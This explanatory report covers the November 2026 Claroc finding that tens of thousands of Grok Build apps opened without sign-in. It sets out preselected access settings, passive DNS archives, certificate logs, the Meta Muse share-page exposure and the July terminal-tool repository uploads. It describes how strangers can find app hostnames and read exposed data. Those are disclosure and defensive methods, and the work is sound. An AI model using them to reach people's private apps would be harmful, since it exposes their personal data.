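# The Grok Build app exposure reported by Claroc in November 2026

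## Grok Build, Claroc and the November 2026 report

On 10 November 2026, the security firm Claroc reported that anyone could open 35,578 web apps made with Grok Build without signing in. Grok Build is a tool inside Grok, the AI assistant of Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). It turns a written description into a working app that its creator can put online. Most of the open apps were harmless, such as games and calculators, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), but some held hospital, corporate or personal data. Employees of SpaceXSI and the social network X had built 24 of them.

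People disagree about what to call the event, because the creators had published these apps themselves and nobody had to break into anything to read them. Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, described a flaw that let data leak ("vibe coding" means making software by describing it to an AI). According to 凤凰网's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026), SpaceXSI answered that Grok apps stay private until their creators share them. This correctly describes the steps, since an app goes online only after its creator clicks Publish. But in the account that Claroc used for its tests, the access setting was "Anyone with the link" unless the creator changed it, and outsiders could search for the links. A creator could therefore share an app with far more people than she meant to, which can reasonably be called a leak but not a hack.

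### From a description to a live app

A user opens Grok in a browser or on a phone and types what the app should do. Grok writes the code and runs it in the same chat, where the user can try the app without looking at the code. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), the announcement of the general release, includes an example request for a calm 3D driving game in an endless forest, with no missions or timers. The finished game is at driver.grok.me. Every published app gets its own address under grok.me, though creators can use a domain they already own instead. The creator chooses who can open the app.

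SpaceXAI put a good deal of work into the sharing features. Grok generates a cover picture for each app, which appears as a preview wherever someone pastes the link. On X, the app appears as a banner with its maker's handle, and a feature called Remix lets other people copy and modify a published app. These features suit a driving game, whose maker presumably wants players.

xAI also promoted the tool for work. Its page for the early version offered planners, trackers and "internal tools that handle real workflows", along with connectors that bring a business's own data into the app. The August release added a separate store for API keys (the passwords a program uses to access another company's service), so that creators didn't have to write them into an app's code. An employee who put a staff list or sales accounts into a Grok app was using the product much as xAI had suggested, and published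 the result the same way as the driving game. In *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data*, Popular AI (2026) advised readers who build something for work to check who can open it before they put real data in.

SpaceXAI introduced Grok Build in July 2026 as an early beta for SuperGrok Heavy subscribers, and opened it to every Grok plan on 19 August, on the web, iOS and Android. The August announcement lists publishing among the features added since July, although the beta's page already offered one-click publishing to a live link. Claroc's report came less than twelve weeks after the general release, and most of the apps in it were probably no older than that.

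### Three names for one company

The maker of Grok changed its name twice in 2026, and articles about Grok Build use all three names. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI about three years after he founded it. Gerut (2026) reported the deal on 2 February in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. In May, Musk revealed the name SpaceXAI and said that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The company adopted the new name publicly on 6 July. SpaceXAI also owns X (Gizmodo, 2026), which explains why apps by X's staff turned up beside those of Grok's makers.

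The second change followed within months. In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, US President Donald Trump called for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in official documents. On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he agreed without giving a date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Six days later he posted a screenshot showing the company's X account with the name "SpaceX Super Intelligence" and the handle @SpaceXSI, as 每日经济新闻's *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026) reported. By 22 October the company was using both forms of the name in its announcements, including SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

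Grok Build thus reached the general public under the name SpaceXAI, and Claroc's findings concern a company that had been called SpaceXSI for about a month. The company's website still uses the domain from its oldest name, xAI, and some journalists kept using that name after the July change.

### The terminal tool and the July uploads

The company has a second product called Grok Build, a coding assistant that works on files on the programmer's own computer. It runs in a terminal, the text window in which a programmer types commands. SpaceXAI's *xai-org/grok-build*, its public code repository, describes it as a "coding agent harness", meaning the program through which an AI model reads files, edits them and runs commands. Because the shared name causes confusion, Appwrite's *Grok Build Mode*, a software vendor's guide to the app builder, explains that the two are different products. A creator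 can, however, export an app's code from the chat to the code-hosting site GitHub and continue working on it in the terminal tool.

In July 2026 the terminal tool had its own privacy scandal. A researcher who publishes as cereblab recorded what version 0.2.93 sent over the network. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes cereblab as an independent AI safety researcher. Programmers usually keep a project in a Git repository, a folder that stores the current files and the history of changes to them. cereblab planted a file with a unique marker in one and told the tool not to open the file. The tool still packed up the repository and sent it to cloud storage that the company rented from Google. cereblab recovered the file word for word from the intercepted upload, along with the project's whole history, and then got the same result with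 a second, unrelated repository.

The size of the upload is hard to explain as a by-product of ordinary work. Any cloud-based assistant has to send some code to the model. But The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that, in a test on a 12 GB repository whose files the model never read, Grok Build sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage. Switching off the "Improve the model" option did not stop the upload, because that option controlled only whether the company could train on the data. cereblab also tested two rival tools, Claude Code and Codex, and found no upload of this kind.

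These captures showed that the company received and stored the files, but not that anyone there read them or trained a model on them. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) relayed one user's report that he had run the tool in his home directory and it had uploaded everything in it, including his SSH keys (which open connections to other computers), his password manager's database and his photographs. That claim goes further than cereblab's evidence, which covered the files that Git was tracking and their history.

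The company reacted within days, saying that from 12 July it no longer retained users' data by default. On 13 July cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw no uploads to storage, so the company had evidently changed a setting on its servers without needing to issue a new version. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". But developers whose repositories contained keys or database passwords might still have to replace them, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) pointed out on 14 July. By 15 July the company had also released the tool's source code under an open licence. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, apparently disabled.

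SpaceXAI said it had respected the choice of users who disabled data upload. Given cereblab's result with "Improve the model", the company presumably meant a different control, perhaps the privacy command it later recommended to individual users. By mid-July it had not explained why the tool uploaded whole repositories by default, how long the company had kept them or how many people the uploads affected.

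This was a different fault from the one in Claroc's report. In July, a program copied files from a programmer's computer to the company without being asked to, even if the programmer had published nothing. In November, strangers could read material not meant for them in apps that people had deliberately put on the web. Someone could be affected by either fault without having used the other product. In both cases, much depended on a default setting that the company had chosen and that a user might never have looked at.

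### Claroc and the terms of its findings

The security firm Claroc has published two reports under the name GhostShares. The first covered content shared from Meta's Muse, and the second covers Grok Build. Claroc's researchers had no privileged access to SpaceXSI's systems. They gathered the apps' names using methods common among security researchers and loaded each app's first page once without signing in, so others could have made the same discovery earlier without disclosing it.

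Understanding Claroc's findings requires four terms, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a café manager asks Grok for a staff rota app for herself and four colleagues. The app shows who works when and includes everyone's phone number in case someone falls ill. She publishes it and sends the link to the other four.

The link contains a hostname, the part of a web address that names the server. In this example, it is example.grok.me. Each published Grok app has its own hostname, so this one leads straight to the rota and nothing else.

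When one of the four taps the link, his phone must first find the server's numerical address, which computers on the internet use to reach each other. It sends the hostname to the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers around the world, and receives the address. The phone can then contact the server and load the rota. This lookup happens before any page or login form appears, and it commonly passes through machines that belong neither to the café nor to SpaceXSI, such as those of the phone's network operator. Some services keep searchable archives of hostnames from such lookups, known as passive DNS, so people can find the name of the manager's app even if she never sent it to them.

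Authentication means checking who a visitor is. If the rota app lets visitors sign in with Google, it can establish that a visitor is Tom, or at least someone who controls Tom's account. Authorization means checking what that visitor is allowed to see or change. Tom is one of the five, so he may read the rota. He might also be allowed to swap his own shifts but not delete the manager's.

An app can check who a user is without checking whether he is allowed to see the data. Suppose a stranger finds the rota and signs in with his own Google account. The authentication has worked, but if the app doesn't then compare his name with the list of five, he can still read the phone numbers. People who build software by describing it will find this fault hard to notice, because the manager sees a working login. One of the two test apps that Claroc built had a fault of this general kind.

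With the setting "Anyone with the link", Grok performs neither check before the app loads. Anyone who has the address can open the first page, and unless the app has its own checks, only the address protects the rota. This is convenient for the café because nobody needs an account or password, and it does no harm as long as only the five colleagues know the hostname.

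## Publishing an app and choosing who can open it

The café manager's rota app is private while she and Grok are working on it. It runs inside her chat and has no address that anyone else could visit, so she can enter the five names, move shifts and ask for changes for weeks without exposing anyone's phone number.

That changes when she clicks Publish. A short form opens, which SpaceXAI called the publish sheet. The company's August announcement illustrated it with a game named Tiny City, showing a status line ("Not published"), a web address, an access setting and the cover picture. Grok has already filled in an address, using four random words as the app's name, according to The Hacker News. About half of the names that Claroc found fit that pattern, so many creators presumably typed their own. In the paid account that Claroc used, the access options shown after clicking Publish were "Anyone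 with the link" (already selected), "Invited users" and "Only you". Once the manager confirms, the rota is live at its hostname and she can send the link to her colleagues.

She therefore makes one decision about access, on a form that otherwise deals with presentation, and she can make it by leaving the setting unchanged. The Tiny City sheet had no field for what the app contains, so a hospital's staff list would go through the same form as a game.

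Many Grok apps have a database, which fills up after publication. The manager might publish the rota with five first names in it and then ask everyone to add a phone number. She would have chosen the access setting, or left it alone, when the app held almost nothing worth protecting, and she would have no particular reason to go back to that setting once the numbers were in.

### What each setting lets a visitor do

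With "Only you", only the creator can open the published app, which lets her use it on a second device, for instance. With "Invited users", people she has named can open it too. Both settings require visitors to sign in so that the server can check who they are before it sends the page. When Claroc requested the first pages of published apps, some servers returned an HTTP 401 error, which Popular AI explains as a demand for authentication. Those apps were presumably on one of the two restricted settings. If the rota were on either setting, a stranger who typed in its exact hostname would get an error instead of the phone numbers.

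The "anyone with the link" setting removes that check. Anyone who has the address can open the app, whether or not the creator sent it to them, and she has no list of who has it. People know the phrase from online documents, but it is easy to misread. A creator who has sent the link to only four people may think the setting limits access to those four.

The app's own code controls what a visitor can do once the app is open, whichever of the three settings is chosen.

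### What changed between July and November

xAI's *Introducing Build Mode* (2026), which announced the beta on 28 July, told subscribers to publish a finished app "to a link anyone can open". It suggested sharing the link with "your team" but did not mention any way to restrict who could open it.

By the general release on 19 August, creators could choose whether to open an app to "just you, anyone with the link, or the whole internet", as SpaceXAI put it. In the Tiny City illustration, the access field reads "Anyone with the link". This is consistent with what Claroc found in November, but it does not prove that the setting was preselected, since the illustrator may have thought it the natural choice for a game.

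The company also posted about access controls from the @grok account on X. The available account of that post is second-hand, from the blog of BASENOR, a shop for Tesla accessories. *Grok Adds App Sharing and Access Controls for Builders* (BASENOR, 2026) described the options as private, team-shared and fully public, and said that apps had previously had "limited visibility controls". It gave the post's time as 00:24 on 20 August in Universal Time, which was the afternoon of 19 August in California, so the post and the launch announcement came out on the same day. The two seem to divide up the audiences differently.

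The lists overlap but are not identical. In the table, ChatGPT Sites is the app builder from OpenAI, a competitor of Grok, and a workspace is an account shared by a company or team.

| Who can open the app | Grok Build, launch announcement of 19 August | Grok Build, Claroc's account in November | ChatGPT Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator | "just you" | "Only you" | Owner and workspace admins (starting setting) |
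| People the creator names | not listed | "Invited users" | Selected users, groups and outside viewers |
| Everyone in the workspace | not listed | not listed | Anyone in the workspace, where supported |
| Anyone who has the address | "anyone with the link" | "Anyone with the link" (preselected) | not listed |
| Everyone | "the whole internet" | not listed | Anyone on the internet, where permitted |

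The form that Claroc saw in November included "invited users", which the August launch announcement did not mention, and no longer offered "the whole internet". The invitation option may have existed at launch even though the announcement omitted it, because BASENOR's "team-shared" sounds like the same option under another name. SpaceXSI may have removed the "whole internet" setting, renamed it, or shown different lists to different accounts.

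The missing option still matters for interpreting the open apps. In August, a creator reading the announcement could have taken "anyone with the link" for a middle setting, more private than "the whole internet". SpaceXAI did not explain the difference there, and may have meant only that search engines would list some apps and not others. In the form Claroc saw, "Anyone with the link" was the widest setting available. The maker of a driving game who wanted thousands of players had to use it, as did a manager who wanted four colleagues to be able to open an app without signing in.

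Claroc's finding that this setting was preselected is based on one paid account. Claroc also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services for AI-built apps, as Cornelißen pointed out in *Grok Build* (2026). There is still little reason to doubt the finding, since anyone with a similar account could have checked it and the August illustration shows the same value in the same place. SpaceXSI's reply that publishing takes several steps and that staff accounts start at "Only you" does not contradict the finding. Claroc's test does not show what users of the free plan saw. As of 12 November, Popular AI had found nothing in the available reporting to establish that SpaceXSI had changed the preselected setting across the platform.

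### ChatGPT's app builder starts with the creator alone

Claroc also shared an app from ChatGPT, where access was set to "Only me" until the researchers changed it. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* also says that new Sites are private by default, though workspace admins may be able to see them.

OpenAI also puts the steps in a different order. The creator first deploys the Site, which gives it an address but leaves it closed to everyone except her and perhaps an admin. She then opens it at that address and looks it over. Only afterwards does she go to a separate Share menu, pick an audience and save, so if she hurries and skips that step, the Site stays closed. In Grok Build, the app gets its address and its audience on the same form, so a creator who hurries through the form has settled both.

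OpenAI also uses a different label for its widest setting, "Anyone on the internet", which is harder to mistake for a small group of friends than "Anyone with the link". If the owner invites someone outside the workspace by email, that person has to sign in with the ChatGPT account that received the invitation.

For large organisations using Enterprise workspaces, public publishing is also off by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace*. An administrator has to switch it on for the workspace and then give particular people or groups permission to use it. Without that permission, an employee can't put a staff list on the open web, whether deliberately or by overlooking the access setting.

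If an app is private by default, the maker of a game must find the Share menu before anyone else can play, and if she forgets, her friends will get a page that doesn't load. A company that wants its users' creations to spread on social media has a reason to avoid this. The open setting probably did no harm for most of what people made with Grok Build.

But creators find out more easily when an app is private by accident than when it is open by accident. If a game is private, the first friend who taps the link complains and the maker fixes it within minutes. A rota left open to everyone seems to work, because all four colleagues can load it, and nobody has cause to tell the manager that anyone else can too. This difference is the best argument for giving only the creator access at first, even if only a small minority of creators ever overlook the setting.

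### How often people keep what is preselected

Psychologists and economists have studied preselected options for decades, mostly in decisions such as joining a pension plan or registering as an organ donor. They usually compare people who get an option unless they refuse it with people who get it only if they ask. The difference in how many people end up with the option is called the default effect.

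Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 such comparisons, covering 73,675 participants, in their 2019 meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions*. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Roughly, if half of people would choose an option when nothing is preselected, about three quarters would end up with it when it is preselected. The effects varied widely between studies and tended to be larger where people could take the preselected option as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would be giving up. Both could apply to a publish sheet, where a newcomer may well assume that the company picked the sensible setting for her.

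Averages like this may exaggerate the true effect, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues gathered more than 200 studies of "nudges", a broader group of techniques that includes reminders and labels as well as defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Adjusted for this bias, the average was 0.04, which would move the share in the example above from 50% to about 52%.

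Defaults may still work despite that correction. The figure of 0.04 is an average over very different techniques, and Maier and colleagues considered the corrected evidence inconclusive for the category that includes defaults. They also found signs that the effects differed widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one hardly does. A preselected setting is more likely than most to be one of these, because, unlike a reminder, it can affect people who never notice it. However, the figure of 0.68 is probably too high as a general estimate, and it shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the effect in Grok Build. Choosing an audience for an app is different from choosing a pension, and some creators will have had strong views about who should see their work.

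### Why the share of open apps does not measure oversight

About 95% of the live apps that Claroc checked opened without sign-in. This doesn't show that nearly all creators overlooked the preselected setting, because many wanted their apps to be open to anyone. Most of the open apps were games, landing pages and calculators, and a landing page is of little use to a business if visitors have to sign in to see it.

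A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Let *w* be the share of creators who wanted anyone to be able to open their app, and let *m* be the share of the others who left the preselected setting in place by mistake. Those who wanted an open app got one, so the share of open apps is

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *m*.

Claroc's count of open apps does not show how many were open by mistake. If 90% of users wanted an open app and half of the rest published one by mistake, 95% of apps would be open, and mistakes would account for 5% of all apps. If only 50% wanted an open app and nine in ten of the rest made the mistake, the total would still be 95%, but mistakes would account for 45% of all apps.

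There is reason to think *w* was high. An app already works in its creator's chat before she publishes it, so people who built something purely for themselves often had no need to publish. Most of those who did publish wanted some kind of audience, but many may have wanted a small one. The café manager, for example, wants other people to open the rota. She might deliberately pick "Anyone with the link" because she believes only her colleagues will ever have the link. Her mistake would then be misjudging how private an address is, not overlooking the setting, and a different preselected setting might not have helped her.

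xAI's announcement suggests that the July beta published every app to a link that anyone could open. If so, an app from those first three weeks could have stayed open without its maker ever seeing an access setting. There were probably few such apps, because only subscribers to the most expensive plan could use the beta.

If Grok Build's default had been "Only you", the count of open apps would have been more informative, because somebody would have had to change the setting for each one. SpaceXSI is better placed than any outsider to measure the default's effect. It could randomly assign different defaults to new accounts and compare what their owners publish, or, if it keeps such records, count how many creators opened the list of settings before confirming.

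## How a stranger can find an address that was never sent to them

The café manager sends her four colleagues a link to the app. On the setting "Anyone with the link", whoever has that link can open the app. Web developers call such an address a capability URL. Other examples are the link in a password-reset email and a link that lets people view a shared photo album without an account.

Sharing this way is sound as long as outsiders can't guess the address or get a copy of it some other way. A password-reset link also expires, usually within hours, so a copy found a month later won't work, whereas a Grok app's address normally keeps working for as long as the app is online and open. The manager can't revoke one person's access to the link without closing or moving the app for everyone.

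Grok suggests names made of four random words, which meet the first condition fairly well. The second condition can fail as soon as somebody opens the app.

### From one tap to a searchable archive

When Tom, one of the four, taps the link, his phone sends the hostname to a recursive resolver, a server that looks up numerical addresses for many phones and computers. His mobile network probably runs it, though some people use one from a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver keeps recent answers in a temporary store called a cache, so that it can reply at once when someone else asks for the same name. If nobody has opened the rota through this resolver lately, it has to find the servers responsible for grok.me and ask them for the rota's numerical address.

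Passive DNS collects its data at this last stage. Florian Weimer presented the technique in 2005 at a conference of FIRST, an international association of security response teams. *Uncovering badness using Passive DNS* (Patnekar, 2020) describes it as sensors that collect "cache miss traffic", meaning the lookups that a resolver could not answer from its own store. The sensors copy the answers as they arrive from other servers and send them to a central archive. An entry typically contains the hostname, the numerical address it led to, and the dates when a sensor first and last saw the pair. Because the resolver sends lookups on its customers' behalf, the entry usually doesn't show that Tom wanted the rota, which protects his privacy but not the phone numbers in the app.

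Resolvers answer most lookups for a popular website from the cache, but the first visit to a newly published app through any resolver is always a cache miss. Tom may not be the first visitor. The manager probably opened the app on her own phone to check it, and the chat service may have fetched the cover picture for the preview when she pasted the link into the staff group chat. Either would have caused a lookup, so the hostname could be in an archive before any of her colleagues has tapped the link.

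Encrypting the DNS lookup doesn't prevent this. Many browsers can now send lookups over an encrypted connection, which stops other people on the café's wifi from reading them. But the resolver still has to read the hostname to answer, and the sensor collects its data from the traffic between the resolver and other DNS servers.

Someone investigating a fake bank site can use these archives to look up its numerical address and find other names that have pointed to the same server. Those names often belong to the same fraudster. *What is passive DNS?* (Fawcett, 2026), a guide from the threat-data supplier Spamhaus, says passive DNS has been an industry-standard tool for more than a decade. But the same kind of search can expose Grok's users, because it can list the names under grok.me as easily as those under a criminal's domain. According to The Hacker News, anyone with an account at such a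 service can search its records by pattern.

No archive is complete, because many resolvers have no sensor. If all five people at the café used resolvers without one, the rota's name might never reach an archive. But the manager can't rely on this, because she doesn't control which resolvers her colleagues' phones use, and a single visit from a hotel or a relative's house could put the name in one.

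### Hostname and path

Many services that share things by link don't have this problem, because they put the secret in a different part of the address. Compare the rota with an imaginary chat service:

- `example.grok.me`
- `service.example/share/7f3k9xq2`

To open the shared chat, the phone looks up only `service.example` in DNS. Everything from the first slash after that name is the path, which the phone sends to the server later, inside the encrypted connection. A passive DNS archive will therefore hold one hostname for all the chats shared there and none of the codes that tell them apart. Grok's scheme puts the part that differs from app to app in the hostname, so DNS has to handle it.

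Hostnames also appear in sources other than passive DNS. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, listed proxy logs (a company's record of the sites its staff visit) and monitoring tools among them. Browsers also usually send the hostname unencrypted when they open a connection, because one server may host many sites and uses the hostname to select the right one.

Links inside an app can also reveal its address. Suppose the rota contains a link to a bus timetable. When Tom taps it, his browser sends the timetable site the address he came from. By default, most current browsers shorten that address to the hostname, which removes the secret part of a shared chat's address. But a Grok app's hostname is the whole secret, so the timetable site still receives it. A site can set browsers not to send this information, and the software vendor Noqta recommends that setting for share pages.

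For a service that runs tens of thousands of programs by unrelated people, giving each its own hostname is safer than putting its name in the path, because browsers use the hostname to keep websites apart. If all Grok apps ran at one hostname, the code in a stranger's game could read whatever the rota had stored in the manager's browser, possibly including the token that keeps her signed in. ChatGPT's app builder also gives each app its own hostname, as The Hacker News noted, though its apps start out closed to strangers.

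SpaceXSI could keep the separate hostnames but require visitors to sign in or use a link with a long random code in its path, which the server would check on the first visit. With the code, the café could still share a link without anyone needing an account. The manager's colleagues would notice no difference, and somebody with only the archived hostname would get an error page.

### Guessing a name and looking one up

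Four random words sound like good protection, and against guessing they are. Suppose, for illustration, that Grok draws each word at random from a list of 2,048. The number of possible names is then

2,048⁴ = 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.76 × 10¹³, or about 18 trillion.

Claroc found 37,571 live apps, and about half of the names it found fitted the four-word pattern, which suggests roughly 18,800 four-word apps. With 1.76 × 10¹³ possible names, a guesser would need about 940 million tries on average to find one of these apps. That would take eleven days at 1,000 tries a second, and the app would most likely be a game. Finding the café's rota at the same rate would take about 280 years on average, because the guesser would have to try half the possible names.

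The real length of Grok's list makes a great difference, because the number of names grows with its fourth power:

| Words in the list | Possible names | Average time to hit any app | Average time to hit one particular app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 15 hours | 16 years |
| 2,048 | 18 trillion | 11 days | 280 years |
| 7,776 | 3,700 trillion | 6 years | 58,000 years |

These figures all assume 1,000 guesses a second, a rate that a server could block. They also assume that Claroc found every app with a four-word name. If there are twice as many, a guesser needs half as long to find any one of them, but the time to find a particular app stays the same.

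The calculation covers only names that Grok suggested and the creator kept. An automated search would find a single word from the 2,048-word list in about two seconds. If the manager names the app with the café's name followed by "rota", a former employee might find it by hand in a few minutes. Names that people choose themselves are easier to remember and print on a poster, which suits a game, but they are also easier to guess and may reveal what the app is for.

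The odds of guessing a name don't matter when someone searches an archive, because the archive returns names that somebody has already looked up. For share links, Noqta recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, which means at least 2¹²⁸ equally likely codes, compared with 2⁴⁴ for the four words in the example. A guesser would have no realistic chance of finding a code of that size. But if the code is in the hostname, the first visitor's lookup can place it in the archive in full, just as it can with the four words.

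### Whether certificates reveal the names too

Certificate logs are a second public record that can reveal hostnames. Before a browser opens an encrypted connection, it checks the site's certificate, a signed file confirming that the server may use that hostname. The organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs, which anyone can search, so that domain owners can notice if someone has obtained a certificate for their domain by fraud.

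Whether the logs reveal a particular Grok app depends on the kind of certificate. A company can obtain one wildcard certificate for every hostname directly under grok.me, and the log then shows the domain but no individual apps. If it obtains a certificate for each app, the log lists each name, possibly before the first visitor arrives. Cornelißen therefore limited his warning about certificate logs to names with individual certificates.

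A wildcard certificate would be the obvious choice for a service with tens of thousands of apps under one domain, since the company could put a new app online without waiting for a new certificate. This is a guess about what SpaceXSI does, but anyone could check by looking at a published app's certificate. The Hacker News said Claroc's list came from "common subdomain discovery methods". That phrase often covers certificate logs as well as passive DNS, so some of the names may have come from the certificate logs.

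A certificate for grok.me does not cover apps on a creator's own domain. An app under the café's domain needs its own certificate or one that also covers the café's other addresses. If the certificate gives the full hostname, that hostname will probably appear in the logs. A stranger searching for Grok apps in general might overlook it because the name doesn't include "Grok", but someone curious about the café would find it easily.

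### Conversation titles in Muse's addresses

Claroc had shown in October that passive DNS could expose shared AI content. Its first GhostShares report concerned Muse, which Meta had announced on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described an assistant that people use through something like a text thread. It works more proactively than an ordinary chatbot, and for longer. People give such an assistant their loan applications and calendars, and sometimes want to show someone the result.

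Users shared a conversation by creating a web page for it. Muse gave each page its own hostname, combining the conversation's title with a random identifier. Claroc's invented example begins "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3". The identifiers were long enough to be hard to guess, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). But hostnames are not secret, as Claroc pointed out, and the first visit to a page could put both its title and its identifier in the DNS archives.

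The researchers searched a commercial archive for the domain that Muse used for shared pages. They had to remove entries left by automated scanners, which also look up names under that domain. This left more than 6,800 hostnames of shared conversations, each a complete address that the researchers could open without guessing. They could often tell the subject from the title before opening the page.

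They looked at a few hundred pages. Most were unremarkable, such as price quotes from small firms and event calendars. They also found a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, a small-business owner's loan application, and a real estate investor's report with addresses, mortgage amounts and income. One user had shared notes for a confidential call with a recruiter about an AI lab, including the name of an internal contact and the time of the call. Cornelißen also mentioned a to-do list containing a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number.

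These pages opened in an ordinary browser without an account. A simple program that requested only the raw page would have received very little, because Muse loaded the conversation afterwards with a script. Someone checking the pages this way might have wrongly concluded that they were empty.

The 6,800 figure counts hostnames, not sensitive conversations. Claroc did not contact the people involved, so some may have been happy for anyone to read what they shared, though this is hard to believe of the loan applicant. Claroc saw no sign that anyone had misused the pages, but it had no good way to tell whether other people had found them first. Searching an archive leaves no trace with Meta until the searcher opens a page, and that visit looks much like one from an ordinary recipient.

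Claroc reported the problem on 8 October through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and published its findings on 18 October. Ars Technica covered them on 20 October, and Meta told reporters it would suspend sharing. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the company was considering "changes to how these links can be discovered". When 40 previously open pages were rechecked that day, twelve days after Claroc's report to Meta, none would load. The pages were apparently still up during the previous two days, when anyone could read how the researchers had found them.

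Meta could close the pages, but it could not remove their 40 addresses from other companies' archives, where they stayed on record, as Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reported. The addresses contained the pages' titles, and a title can reveal something even after its page is gone. One example, adapted from Cornelißen, is "loan application" followed by the name of a bakery.

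### What is different about Grok Build

Grok's suggested names reveal less than Muse's titles did because they are four random words. A person reading the archive has to open the app to learn what it is, so the old entry is nearly useless once the creator closes the app. This advantage is lost when creators type their own names, some of which presumably describe the contents as plainly as Muse's titles did.

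Muse and Grok also gave users different choices. According to Claroc, Muse users could share a conversation only through a link to a public page, so the only way to keep it private was not to share it. A Grok creator can restrict an app to invited people, who must then sign in, but the form Claroc saw was set to open by default.

An exposed Grok app can also do more harm over time than an exposed Muse page. A Muse page showed a conversation, but a Grok app's database may keep filling for months after the first visitor's lookup puts the app's name in an archive. If the app is badly made, a stranger might be able to change the data as well as read it.

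Meta could suspend the feature relatively easily because Muse users could continue their conversations without it. If SpaceXSI closed every open Grok app, it would take down thousands of games and landing pages that their makers want strangers to visit.

### Forwarded links and search engines

Passive DNS is only one way a link can get out, and probably not the most common. Tom can forward the rota to a friend who might cover his shift, and the friend can post it in a larger group. He doesn't have to break any rule to do this, because the link looks like any other. Security software also adds copies. Some programs open links in incoming messages to check them for malware, and some people submit suspicious addresses to public scanning websites, which save what they find. Cornelißen reported that Claroc found more than 75 stored Muse pages on one of these sites, urlscan.io.

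Search engines usually discover pages by following links from other pages. If the manager has only sent the rota's address in private messages, a search engine has no obvious way to reach it. If someone posts the address on a public forum, a search engine can follow it, and people can then find the rota by searching for words in it. They don't need an archive account or knowledge of DNS, and they don't have to be looking for Grok apps.

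This happened to several chatbots before Grok Build existed. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's results. OpenAI called the feature responsible a short-lived experiment and ended it, saying it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Musk responded by promoting his own chatbot, posting "Grok FTW" (for the win). By late August, shared Grok conversations were in Google's results too, and Fortune (2025) noted that Grok's Share button, unlike OpenAI's, came with no warning that a chat could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats in an in-app feed, where search engines also picked them up, and many users did not realise they were posting to it.

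A year before Grok Build, strangers had already reached chats belonging to the Grok company's own users, although by a different route.

It happened again in late July 2026, when shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appeared in Google's results. According to Cornelißen, search engines could find those conversations because somebody had posted the links in public. He pointed out that a Muse page could be found once a single recipient had opened it. Following the usual advice never to post a link publicly gives a user some protection against search engines, but none against a DNS archive.

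Website owners have two common ways of keeping pages out of search results, and people sometimes mistake them for access controls. Owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, not to load certain parts of a site. Muse had one that covered its shared pages, but it had no effect on passive DNS, which never loads a page, or on a person with a browser. Owners can also have the server send a "noindex" instruction with a page to ask search engines not to list it. Robots.txt can stop noindex from working, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never loads the page and so never receives the instruction. The search engine may then still list the bare address if another site links to it, and that address is all a stranger needs to open a Grok app.

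Even a quick correction may come too late, because other people may already have made copies. During the Claude episode, a public project set out to take screenshots of shared conversations before anyone could close them, and later expanded to Grok and three Chinese chatbots, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. If somebody has copied the rota, switching it to "Only you" will block new visitors but won't remove the phone numbers from the copy.

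## Counting the apps that opened without sign-in

For Grok Build, Claroc had more than six times as many names to go through as for Muse. At one minute per app, a person working full time would need about fifteen weeks to look through the open apps alone, so Claroc used software for most of the sorting and had people check part of the result.

The researchers first collected hostnames under grok.me, including names from DNS records. They loaded each app's first page once, without signing in, and recorded whether the page loaded, the server required a sign-in, or the address no longer led to a live app. An AI model then screened the open apps' contents, and people reviewed a sample, according to *马斯克Grok泄露自家机密！SpaceX特斯拉工资绩效全曝光，患者隐私也没逃过* (henry, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

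If the café's rota had been on the list, it would have counted as open as soon as its first page loaded. The model would presumably have picked out the names and phone numbers. A person would have looked at the rota only if it was in the sample.

### From 43,601 hostnames to 35,578 open apps

Popular AI gave the fullest account of the numbers. The percentages here follow from them.

| | Number | Share of addresses tried | Share of live apps |
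|---|---|---|---|
| Hostnames found | 43,601 | | |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 | 100% | |
| Live apps | 37,571 | 86.3% | 100% |
| Opened without sign-in | 35,578 | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| Answered HTTP 401 (sign-in required) | 1,993 | 4.6% | 5.3% |

The last two rows add up to the number of live apps, so every live app fell into one group or the other. Claroc did not try 50 hostnames, but even if all of them had been live and restricted, the share of open apps would have been 94.6% instead of 94.7%.

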